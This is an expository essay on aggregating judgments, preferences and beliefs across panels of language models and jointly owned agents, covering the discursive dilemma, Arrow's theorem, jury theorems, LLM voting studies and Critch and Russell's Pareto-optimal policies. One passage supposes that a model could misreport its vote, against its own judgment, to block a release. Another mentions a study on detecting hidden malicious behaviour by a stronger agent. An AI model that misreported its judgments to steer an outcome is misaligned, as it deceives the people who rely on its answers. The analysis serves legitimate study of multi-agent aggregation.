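Asking for numbers instead of yes or no doesn't prevent inconsistent group answers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Every expert multiplies correctly. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Averaging can produce the same kind of inconsistency. Dietrich and List prove a similar impossibility theorem for any problem in which three or more questions jointly constrain one another.

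### Premises, conclusions and the order of voting

In premise-based voting, the panel votes on the premises and derives the conclusion. The company then releases the program, although two of the three models advised against it. In conclusion-based voting, the panel votes only on release, and the company holds the program back. This follows the majority's advice but produces no group judgment on the tests, which is a problem for engineers who want to know what to fix.

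The choice between premise-based and conclusion-based voting also affects which mistakes the company makes. Suppose nine models each have a 65 percent chance of judging a premise correctly, and all their errors are independent. If both premises are true, premise-based voting leads to release 69 percent of the time. Conclusion-based voting leads to release only 32 percent of the time, because each model has a 42 percent chance of accepting both premises. If one premise is false, premise-based voting leads to a mistaken release 14 percent of the time, and conclusion-based voting 3 percent. A company that fears a bad release much more than a delay therefore has a reason to let the models vote on the conclusion.

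A panel that votes sequentially decides on the statements one at a time and treats earlier verdicts as binding. Many groups do this without planning to. In an example from List and Pettit, a political party promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and in September it must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. For the three models, the result depends on the order of the votes. If the panel votes on the two premises first, it must favour release. If it first rejects release and then accepts that the tests are valid, it must deny that valid tests suffice. If it rejects release and then accepts that valid tests suffice, it must declare the tests invalid. These results match the opinions of Models 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so whoever sets the order decides which model's opinion the panel adopts.

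Other rules do no better with these votes. One rule picks the consistent set of answers that differs least from the models' answers, but the three models' own sets tie. Another accepts only what all three models accept, but they agree on nothing, so the panel would have no view.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the dilemma cannot arise if an odd number of members can be arranged in a line so that, for each statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, whose answers are consistent. Models that differ only in how cautious they are might form such a line. The three models above cannot, because each disagrees with the other two on one of the statements and so would have to be at an end, and a line has only two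 ends.

Premise-based voting also gives members a reason to misreport their judgments. Model 2 could stop the release by voting, against its own judgment, that the tests are invalid, which would make the first premise fail. Dietrich and List prove that a voting rule can prevent such manipulation only if it decides each question using only the votes on that question, which premise-based voting does not do. Whether a model would misreport depends on what information it has about the other votes and whether it puts the outcome ahead of answering truthfully. A developer can reduce the risk by not telling the models how the program will combine their answers.

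### Whether the panel's view is its own

A premise-based group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe a company whose three worker-owners must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker denies a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise passes by two votes to one, so the group gives up the pay rise.

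If all three workers had denied all three premises, they would still have unanimously opposed the sacrifice, and the group would have rejected it too. The members' opinions on the sacrifice are the same in both cases, but the group's decision is different. List and Pettit infer from this that a group's attitudes can differ from its members'.

The group still depends on its members, because their opinions on the premises determine the result. A critic can also question whether the workers really oppose the decision, since any one of them could have blocked the sacrifice by changing a single vote on a premise. If they foresaw the result and voted sincerely, they arguably cared more about following their procedure than about the pay rise, so the group's decision reflects an attitude its members hold. This argument doesn't carry over easily to a panel of language models, because a model that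 doesn't know what will happen to its vote can't choose to block the result and hasn't accepted the procedure.

A more serious difficulty is that a developer can easily compute a premise-based result for models that do not form a group. She could take answers from three old transcripts, apply the rule and get a conclusion that none of the models reached. She could then switch to conclusion-based voting and get the opposite conclusion, without any model changing its answers. The workers run their own company and may have agreed on how to vote, whereas the developer chose the panel's rule. Unless the models follow the verdict in their later work, the panel lacks the acquiescence that Pettit requires of a group agent. Its "view" is then better understood as the developer's policy for using the models' answers.

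The divergence matters if the models act on the verdict. Suppose the same three instances then write the release notes and plan the next version, with the panel's decisions in their context. If Model 3 plans on the assumption that the tests are valid, an observer who knows the panel's verdict will predict Model 3's work better than one who knows only its original opinion. This is evidence that the verdict functions as a group attitude, though the observer would also have to check that Model 3 hadn't simply been persuaded.

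### Preferences that go round in a circle

Members can also vote on their preferences. Suppose the company is choosing between releasing the program now (A), giving it to a small group of testers (B) and waiting (C). From best to worst, one model ranks these A-B-C, a second B-C-A and a third C-A-B. The third model might rank B last because it thinks a limited test combines the risks of a release with the drawbacks of a delay.

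Suppose three models each have a sensible ranking of A, B and C, but two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences then form a cycle, as Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. No utility function can represent such a panel, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

The cycle resembles the discursive dilemma, and *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) compares the two. The majority accepts the statements "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" but rejects "A is better than C", which follows from them.

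Kenneth Arrow proved in the twentieth century that replacing majority voting with some other way of combining rankings does not remove the difficulty. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, applies to two or more individuals who rank at least three alternatives. No method of combining their rankings meets all five of these conditions:

- *Universal domain.* The method accepts any combination of individual rankings.
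- *Ordering.* The group's preferences form a complete ranking without cycles.
- *Weak Pareto principle.* If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- *Non-dictatorship.* No member's preferences automatically become the group's, whatever the others think.

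Majority voting between pairs of options meets every condition except ordering. Amartya Sen concluded from the theorem that rankings contain too little information, and that a method may also need to compare how much different people gain or lose. Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning. A developer could ask each model to rate the options from 0 to 10 and add up the ratings, which avoids cycles. But she would have to assume that an 8 from one model means as much as an 8 from another, and the models may use the scale differently.

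### Nine models and three winners

Even without a cycle, a panel's preference can depend on the voting rule. Suppose four of nine models rank three options A-B-C, three rank them C-B-A, and two rank them B-C-A.

| Rule | How it counts | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The option with the most first places wins | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Instant runoff | The option with the fewest first places drops out, and its votes go to the next choice | B drops out, then C beats A by 5 to 4 | C |
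| Borda count | A first place earns 2 points and a second place 1 | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |
| Pairwise majority | The option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote wins | B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3 | B |

Depending on the voting rule, a developer could count the votes correctly and report any of the three options as the panel's preference. Plurality voting selects immediate release, even though five of the nine models rank it last. Instant runoff eliminates the limited test in the first round, even though a majority would choose the limited test over either of the other options in a head-to-head vote.

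Under plurality, this panel chooses A when all three options are available. If waiting becomes impossible, the three models that wanted to wait support the limited test, B, which then beats A by 5 to 4. The panel's choice among three options therefore does not reveal its preference between A and B. No single set of fixed scores for the options can predict both choices, even though such scores can represent each model's ranking perfectly.

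Pairwise majority avoids this problem here because the options lie on a scale from bold to cautious, and no model ranks the middle one last. On other questions it can produce a cycle and no winner. The Borda count always produces scores but violates independence. If the two models that ranked the options B-C-A switched to C-B-A, every model would still rank A and C in the same order as before, but the scores would change from 8 each to 8 for A and 10 for C.

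With only two options, all four rules agree. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only rule that treats voters equally, treats options equally, always gives a result and lets any one voter's change of mind break a tie. A developer could therefore ask the panel about two options at a time, but whoever chooses the pairs and their order may then affect the outcome.

### When a vote is an estimate

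The models may disagree about when to release a program because they weigh risk differently. Whether the tests are valid, however, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's vote. A majority vote can be used to estimate that answer, and Condorcet's jury theorem gives the conditions under which the estimate is good.

Suppose n models, an odd number, each have a probability p of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their votes are independent, the majority is correct with probability

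P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2.

If each model is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of three models is right 78 percent of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 90 percent of the time. Accuracy approaches 100 percent as the panel grows. But if each model is right 40 percent of the time, a panel of nine is right only 27 percent of the time, and adding models lowers that further.

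On this reading, a developer can choose between voting rules by testing which one most often gives the right answer to past questions whose answers are known. The discursive dilemma also becomes less of a problem. If independent models are each more likely than not to be right about every statement, including the conclusion, then a large enough panel will almost certainly be right about all of them, and its judgments will be consistent because true statements can't contradict each other. The conclusion has to be included because a model that is 65 percent accurate on each of two true premises will accept a conclusion that depends on both only 42 percent of the time.

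Independence is the harder condition to meet. Given the correct answer, one model's vote must provide no information about another's. Models that learned from similar data, read the same prompt or examined the same faulty log tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) represents this kind of shared influence as a hidden switch that, when on, makes many agents more likely to give the same wrong answer.

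Dietrich and List prove a version of the theorem for voters who share such influences. Suppose the evidence is fair in 90 percent of cases, where each model is right 80 percent of the time, and misleading in the other 10 percent, where each is right only 20 percent of the time. A single model is then right in 74 percent of all cases. A bigger panel does better, but its accuracy cannot exceed 90 percent however many models join, because a larger panel is more likely to be wrong in the misleading cases.

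### Experiments with voting language models

Researchers have mostly studied panels of language models on questions with known answers. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of deciding on six sets of questions. Each discussion had three agents, which used the same Llama 3 model with different expert personas. Four of the methods were voting rules: agents cast one vote each, ranked the answers in a system similar to the Borda count, divided points among the answers, or approved any number of them. The other three methods required agreement from more than half of the agents, more than two thirds, or all of them.

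With the smaller version of Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters, voting scored 54.8 percent on murder mysteries, against 28.4 percent for consensus. This gap is poor evidence for voting because it disappeared with the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 59.6 percent with voting and 60.9 percent with consensus. The larger model did better alone, at 66.8 percent, when it wrote out its reasoning. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the change to the larger model being able to follow the prompt in the consensus runs, which the smaller one had failed to do. On reading comprehension, voting kept a lead of more than 13 points with both models. However, voting groups had to talk for three rounds before deciding, while consensus groups needed 1.4 on average, so the decision method was not the only difference between them.

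Approval voting often failed to produce a decision. With the smaller model, 59 percent of discussions on a test of general knowledge still had no winner after five rounds, because the agents tended to approve most answers. When an agent approves every answer, its preferences among them cannot be inferred from its ballot. A panel of models that have learned to be agreeable may therefore falsely appear to agree when the voting rule does not force them to choose.

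Kaesberg and colleagues also varied how much the agents influenced one another, using questions that require several steps of reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 3 points when each agent had to write its own answer before reading the others', and by about 7 points when agents could see one another's latest solutions but not discuss them. Accuracy fell slightly with more rounds of discussion before the vote and rose slightly with more agents. One would expect these results from the jury theorem, since early discussion pulls the agents towards the first answer and makes their errors less independent.

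Giving the panel models from different companies does not ensure independence either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority opinion of 100 human annotators, and used the average correlation φ between two judges' errors to estimate the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

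n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ).

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of equally similar judges would be worth about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items and the best single judge on 71.8 percent, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or modelling each judge's typical errors, recovered at most 11 percent of the shortfall from 94 percent.

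The human majority is an imperfect answer key. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. If so, the panel is better than its score suggests, but its votes are no more independent. On two other sets of questions, the panel was again worth between two and three independent votes, and the best single judge beat it by 6.5 points on one and 2.5 on the other.

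A majority vote can also hide doubt. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined how language models judge a claim when the evidence conflicts and they can report the conflict instead of taking a side. On one dataset, single judges took a side in 84.0 percent of such cases, and panels of three that decided by majority did so in 88.7 percent. On another dataset, voting made no difference. Most of the one-sided verdicts came from panels in which all three judges took a side, so the vote mainly amplified a bias they shared. When the judges could choose from a more detailed set of verdicts, in almost half of the remaining failures one judge reported the conflict and the other two outvoted it.

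Discussion seems to help more when the models differ. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google deliberated about a physical estimate, an expert evaluation, signs of hidden malicious behaviour by a stronger agent, and forecasts of future events. In all four studies, deliberation improved the group's judgments beyond what aggregation alone could achieve, and improved the individual models' judgments too. The benefit depended on using models from different families. This may explain the contrast with the results of Kaesberg and colleagues, whose agents all ran on one model and had little to learn from one another.

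There is less reason to treat the panel as a substitute for a varied group of people when a question has no correct answer. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) used a measure that political scientists had developed for citizens' assemblies to study groups of language models. The models showed about a third of the diversity of perspectives found in human assemblies. Deliberation brought people's views closer together but moved the models' views further apart. A panel's majority on such a question may therefore reflect a narrow range of starting views, and discussion does not reliably bring the models to agreement.

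Kaesberg and colleagues and Kohli counted votes on separate questions, and no one seems to have tested the discursive dilemma directly on language models. An experimenter could give three models many cases like the release decision, record their answers to all three statements, and count how often the majority's answers contradict each other. She would first have to check that each model's own answers are consistent. List and Pettit assume this about people, but it is not guaranteed for language models. If consistent models judged each premise by tossing a coin, the dilemma would arise in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9 percent, for a panel of three, and in about a quarter of cases for a very large panel. It would arise less often if the models' judgments were highly correlated, and never if their answers were identical. A low rate of contradiction would therefore be weak evidence that the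 panel reasons well as a group, since it could also mean that the models nearly always agree and the panel is little different from a single voter.

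## Two agents with different beliefs that adopt one policy

Two agents can also agree in advance on a policy, a rule that specifies what to do after every possible observation, and let it act for both of them. Two families could share a household robot this way, and two companies could share a program that schedules work in their data centre. Both sides have reason to insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no alternative is better for one of them without being worse for the other. An observer can then treat the robot as a single agent with its own utility function if the two families agree about how likely things are. If they disagree, this usually works only in a much weaker sense.

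### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved the result for agents with the same beliefs in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Unlike Arrow, he considered one fixed set of members' preferences, not a method that must work for every possible set. The members and the group rank lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with probabilities everyone accepts. Harsanyi assumed that:

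1. Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. The group also ranks them by the expected value of some utility function U.
3. Whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that U is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

These assumptions allow negative weights. Every weight is positive if the third condition is replaced with a stronger version, the strong Pareto condition, which also requires the group to prefer one lottery to another whenever some member does and no member has the opposite preference.

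Suppose agents A and B schedule work for two companies that share a data centre, and must choose among three plans.

| Plan | A's utility | B's utility | Sum with equal weights | Sum with A's weight tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's jobs first | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Mixed schedule | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| B's jobs first | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With equal weights the group chooses the mixed schedule, and with A's weight tripled it puts A's jobs first.

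The group has to add utilities because multiplying them can make it prefer one plan to another when every agent is indifferent between the two. Tossing a coin between "A's jobs first" and "B's jobs first" gives each agent an expected utility of 5. If a fourth plan gave each agent 5 for certain, both would be indifferent between it and the coin toss, so the group should be too. But multiplying gives 25 for the fourth plan and 0 for the coin toss, whichever way the coin lands. Adding gives 10 for both options.

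The conclusion doesn't require a group to respect unanimity perfectly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a group that nearly meets such conditions still has a utility function close to a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

Harsanyi repeatedly used the theorem to justify utilitarianism, as Mongin (1994) notes. The standard objection, according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, is that the numbers may have no connection to anyone's well-being, so adding them up may not support utilitarianism. A and B can ignore this objection if they only want a policy they both accept, but they still have to agree on the weights.

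### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi proved that weights exist but didn't say what they should be, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Even "equal weights" has no clear meaning yet. If we multiply all of A's utilities by ten, they still describe the same choices by A, but the equal-weight sums become 100, 66 and 10, and the group now puts A's jobs first.

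One solution is to scale each member's utilities so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1, and then add the members' utilities. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of this rule from different sets of axioms. The worst and best outcomes come from the currently available options in one version and from all conceivable options in the other.

The choice of which outcomes set the scale can change which plan wins. In an example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce, four children would each get 1,001 toys under plan x and 1,000 under plan y, while a fifth child would die under x and be cured of a fatal illness under y. If only these two plans set the scale, one extra toy counts as much for each of the four as survival does for the fifth, and x wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy is worth almost nothing and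 y wins. The second scale gives the sensible answer here, but someone has to decide which outcomes are conceivable. A designer could reduce an agent's influence by adding a catastrophe to its list of outcomes, because the differences between its other outcomes would then count for less.

John Nash's bargaining solution (1950) avoids comparing utilities between agents. Let d₁ and d₂ be what the two agents would get if they failed to agree. They should choose the option, or lottery over options, that maximises the product of their gains:

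(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂).

Multiplying A's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. If A and B both get 0 without a deal, the best choice is the mixed schedule, with a product of 36. If A could instead get 5 without a deal by renting computers elsewhere, the best choice would be a lottery that puts A's jobs first with probability 3/8 and otherwise uses the mixed schedule. A's expected utility would be 7.5 and B's would be 3.75. A gets more because it has less to lose if talks fail, which is realistic but not obviously fair.

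Peitler and Schlag note that Nash's solution cannot be interpreted as the choice of a group that maximises expected utility. Such a group would value the lottery at an average of its values for the two schedules, so it could never prefer the lottery to both. In the example, if A's weight is 3 and B's is 2, both schedules are worth 30 to the group, and so is every lottery between them. The group would therefore accept the bargain, but it would have no reason to choose a probability of 3/8 over any other. The weights also depend on A's outside offer, so they are not a stable fact about what the group values.

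### A bet on the weather

In Harsanyi's lotteries, everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose instead that agent A thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9 and agent B thinks it is 0.1. They have to divide 100 hours of computing time, and the weather doesn't affect their work. Each agent's utility is the fraction of the hours it gets.

An even split gives each agent 0.5. But they could agree that A gets everything if it rains and B gets everything if it stays dry. Each then expects 0.9, so both prefer this bet to the even split, although neither cares about the weather.

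Now consider a group with one belief and one utility function. It thinks that rain has probability q, and it gives A's share a weight of w and B's a weight of 1 − w. The bet is worth

q · w + (1 − q) · (1 − w).

Always giving everything to A is worth w, and always giving everything to B is worth 1 − w. The value of the bet is an average of these two numbers, so it cannot be higher than both. With equal weights, every division is worth the same, and the group might choose the bet. But it would value the reverse bet just as highly, even though that bet gives B everything if it rains and leaves each agent with an expected share of only 0.1.

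Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example where even a lucky tie does not help. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. The robot will see the cake before deciding how to divide it.

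If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Sharing the cake equally would give each 20. A robot with a fixed weight r on Alice's utility and 1 − r on Bob's compares weighted utilities of 30r for giving Alice everything, 20 for sharing, and 30(1 − r) for giving Bob everything.

| Weight r on Alice | What the robot does with either colour | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
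|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Shares the cake equally | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

The colour makes no difference because it doesn't change how much either owner enjoys the cake. At a weight of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between sharing the cake and giving all of it to one particular owner, so it could let the colour break the tie. The other owner would then never get more than half the cake, and would expect at most 20. So whatever the robot's fixed weight, at least one owner expects less from it than from the bet.

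### Weights that follow the predictions

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy has to change the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose the robot has made observations o. Let Pᵢ(o) be the probability that member i's original beliefs gave to those observations, given what the robot had done up to then. Let Eᵢ(a) be the expected utility of action a for member i, according to i's own beliefs. For some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the policy always chooses the action that maximises

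w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁(a) + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂(a).

In the cake example, suppose each owner starts with a weight of 0.5. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90 percent of the total weight, which is above 2/3, so the robot gives her the whole cake. If Alice had been 60 percent sure of red and Bob 60 percent sure of green, whoever was right would have ended up with only 60 percent of the total, and the robot would have shared the cake. Both owners would also prefer to share, because a bet that each believed they had a 60 percent chance of winning would be worth 18 to them, which is less than sharing.

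Small disagreements add up over a long series of observations. If A thinks each day has a 60 percent chance of rain, B thinks 40 percent, and both regard the days as independent, each rainy day multiplies A's weight relative to B's by 1.5. If they start with equal weights, A has about 98 percent of the weight after ten straight rainy days. If A and B have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes and Harsanyi's theorem follows as a special case.

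The policy can still be described as that of a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In the first, Alice's beliefs are correct and only her utility counts, while in the second, Bob's beliefs are correct and only his utility counts. The starting weights are the agent's initial probabilities for the two worlds, and a red cake is evidence that it is in Alice's. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it would be optimal for such an agent. So the policy does maximise one utility function, but this function depends on whose world the agent is in, which is not a fact about the cake or anything else in the kitchen.

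This could mislead anyone estimating the weights from behaviour. If the scheduler gives A more and more computing time over a wet month, it may look as if the group now cares more about A, or A has taken control. The scheduler may only be settling a bet that both agents accepted at the start.

Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs before they choose a policy and still disagree. This is a strong assumption, because learning that someone else expects a green cake is often a reason to be less sure that it will be red. The policy also has to stay in force after one side has lost. B might agree to the scheduler in April and try to switch it off in May, once B's weight has fallen to almost nothing. Critch and Russell acknowledge this problem for contracts, and leave to future work the cases where the owners keep some control over the system. Critch's main motive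 was to make joint ownership attractive to nations that might otherwise race to build powerful AI systems separately, and those nations would be tempted to withdraw in the same way. A follow-up paper, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018), implemented an agent with shifting weights and studied its behaviour in a simple environment.

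### Why the group cannot simply average

Alternatively, the group could combine its members' beliefs into a group belief and their utilities into a group utility, then maximise expected utility with the two. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that only dictatorial procedures for combining beliefs meet four conditions: the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, its values depend only on the members' values, it adopts any belief all its members share, and its decisions are always Pareto-optimal.

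Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, started from the members' preferences between uncertain prospects and reached a similar conclusion. If two members differ in both beliefs and utilities, a group that maximises expected utility and follows unanimous strict preferences must copy one member's beliefs and utilities. Under the strong Pareto condition, no such group preference is possible.

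In the rain bet, the group can respect unanimity only if it values each prospect by adding A's and B's expected utilities, with some weights a and b. If it rains, an hour for A then counts for 0.9a and an hour for B counts for 0.1b, a ratio of 9a to b. If it stays dry, the ratio is a to 9b. But a group with one belief and one utility function must have the same ratio in both kinds of weather, because the group's probability of rain multiplies the value of A's hours and B's hours equally. The two ratios match only if one weight is zero, which makes the other agent a dictator. The strong Pareto condition requires both weights to be positive, so even a dictatorship violates it.

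The group could avoid the contradiction by valuing the same outcome differently in different weather, for instance by caring more about A's hours when it rains. Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that this works but leaves the group's beliefs undetermined. All the group's choices would be the same whether it thought rain unlikely and cared a great deal about A's hours when it rains, or thought rain likely and cared about them less. When Mongin added assumptions that determine the group's probabilities, versions of the impossibility returned.

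Vaguer beliefs help only in some cases. Suppose A finds any chance of rain between 40 and 70 percent plausible, and B finds any chance between 50 and 90 percent plausible. If neither favours any figure within its range, a group that uses only probabilities both accept can give both agents weight. But Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves that if agents find some probabilities more plausible than others, the group can give every agent weight only if they agree on a most plausible one. If A's is 60 percent and B's is 61, the group has to ignore one of the agents. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds the requirement that the group never rank one option at least as high as another when no member does. Even members who accept the same range of probabilities then end up with a dictator, unless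 the range is a single probability.

### Agreement that rests on a mistake

All these results rely on the principle that a group should follow its members when they agree. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) objects that this principle is unconvincing when members agree only because they hold contradictory beliefs. Its example is two gentlemen about to fight a duel. Each gives winning a utility of 1, not fighting 0 and dying −5, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. Both therefore prefer to fight, since each expects a utility of at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1. But they can't both be right about their chances, and at even odds each would have an expected utility of −2.

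Such "spurious unanimity" can also affect voting rules. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters want to pass an amendment and others want to block it, and each side believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with it. Both sides support a two-thirds rule because each expects to win under it.

Gilboa and colleagues propose that a group should have to follow its members' unanimous preference only when the members agree on the probabilities of the outcomes involved. The group's utility function is then a linear combination of the members' utility functions, and its beliefs are a linear combination of their beliefs. If Alice and Bob's robot followed this rule with equal weights, it would think red and green equally likely. It would value the bet at 15 for each owner and sharing the cake at 20 for each, so it would share the cake even though both owners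 would rather bet.

Whether the robot should overrule Alice and Bob depends on the policy's purpose. Gilboa and colleagues ask what a society should endorse, and a government has good reason not to promote a duel that both duellists want only because each is overconfident about winning. Critch and Russell ask which policy two parties would choose over keeping control themselves, and Alice and Bob have little reason to hand the cake to a robot that ignores a deal they both want. Critch and Russell's answer is the better guide to what two independent agents will adopt, as long as the agents can enforce the bet.

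Averaging beliefs also makes a group revise them inconsistently. In a version of the duel from Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021), the second gentleman may have a superior weapon. Averaging the two men's beliefs gives a 50 percent chance that the first is stronger, 10 percent that the second is, and 40 percent that the second has the better weapon. Then both men learn that the second man's weapon isn't better. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities after new evidence, the group should be 83 percent sure that the first man would win. But if each man updates his own beliefs and the group averages again, the result is 72 percent. With the utilities in Dietrich's example, the group favours a duel at 83 percent and opposes it at 72, so someone who controls when the news arrives could exploit the difference.

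Dietrich proposes that the group still add its members' utilities but combine their beliefs geometrically. With two equal members, the group multiplies their probabilities for each possible state of the world, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the group has to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when they share all their beliefs. Dietrich proves that rules of this kind are then the only continuous ones under which the group both maximises expected utility and follows Bayes' rule. The group may still reject a duel that both men want, because their beliefs differ.

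Gilboa and colleagues' condition also has difficulty with what *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls "complementary ignorance", where agents agree on a probability only because they have different information. Suppose a machine breaks down when two switches are both on. One agent has seen that the first switch is on, the other has seen that the second is on, and each thinks the switch it hasn't seen is equally likely to be on or off. Both give a breakdown a 50 percent chance. If both are willing to run the machine at that risk, the condition requires the group to be willing too, although their combined information shows that the machine will break down. Geometric pooling gives the right answer because it rules out every possibility that either agent has ruled out, which leaves only "both on". This also makes geometric pooling dangerous when an agent is wrongly certain. If the first agent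 misread its switch, the group gives the truth a probability of zero, and no later evidence can change that under Bayes' rule. It would be safer for the agents to tell each other what they saw before combining their beliefs, so that each can check the other's switch.

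## Components and voters modelled as one agent

Someone who comes across several agents at work often has no agreed policy or voting rule to look up, and must judge from their behaviour whether to treat them as one agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test for this. A group counts as an agent if an observer can correctly predict its joint actions by treating them as the rational pursuit of a goal. The predictions must also hold when someone intervenes, for instance by taxing the members. The members need not have a common plan or even know about one another, and the test does not check for the representational and motivational states that List, as Fourie reports, requires of an agent.

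Jørgensen and colleagues want such a test because several simple AI systems might unintentionally form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has. Checking each system separately would not reveal those goals.

### Causal games and mechanisms

A causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, overriding its rule. A causal model can represent the fact that a falling barometer is a sign of rain but pushing its needle down does not bring rain. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extended such models to strategic situations. In a causal game, some variables are chance events, some are agents' decisions, and some are agents' utilities.

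*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares that can go left or right. The floor is icy, so 25 percent of the time the mouse slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and otherwise on the left, and the mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese. Going right gives an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gives 0.3, so the mouse goes right.

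Each variable also has a *mechanism variable*, which records the rule that produces its value. The cheese's mechanism is its 90 percent chance of being on the right, and the decision's mechanism is the mouse's rule, "go right". Suppose an experimenter intervenes on the cheese's mechanism by putting the cheese on the left in 90 percent of trials. Once the mouse has learned this, its rule changes to "go left". If the experimenter instead moves the cheese on a single trial, after the mouse has learned to go right, only an ordinary variable changes and the mouse still goes right.

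Kenton and colleagues define agents by how they adapt when mechanisms change. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as a plug would, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

### Why a constant utility function makes anything an agent

A *rationality relation* lists, for every situation, the decision rules that an agent with a given utility function might choose. The list depends on the definition of rationality. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best response, which allows a rule if no other rule would give the agent higher expected utility with everything else unchanged. The mouse's list contains only "go right" when the cheese is usually on the right, and both "go left" and "go right" when the two sides are equally likely. A mechanism counts as an agent with a certain utility function if the rule it follows is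 on the list in every situation.

With two agents, each agent's list depends on the other's rule. In the battle of the sexes game, a couple choose separately between the opera and a football match. Going to the opera together is worth 2 to her and 1 to him, going to the football together is worth 1 to her and 2 to him, and spending the evening apart is worth nothing to either. The game has three Nash equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or she picks the opera with probability 2/3 and he picks it with probability 1/3. The causal game includes all three and does not determine which one will occur.

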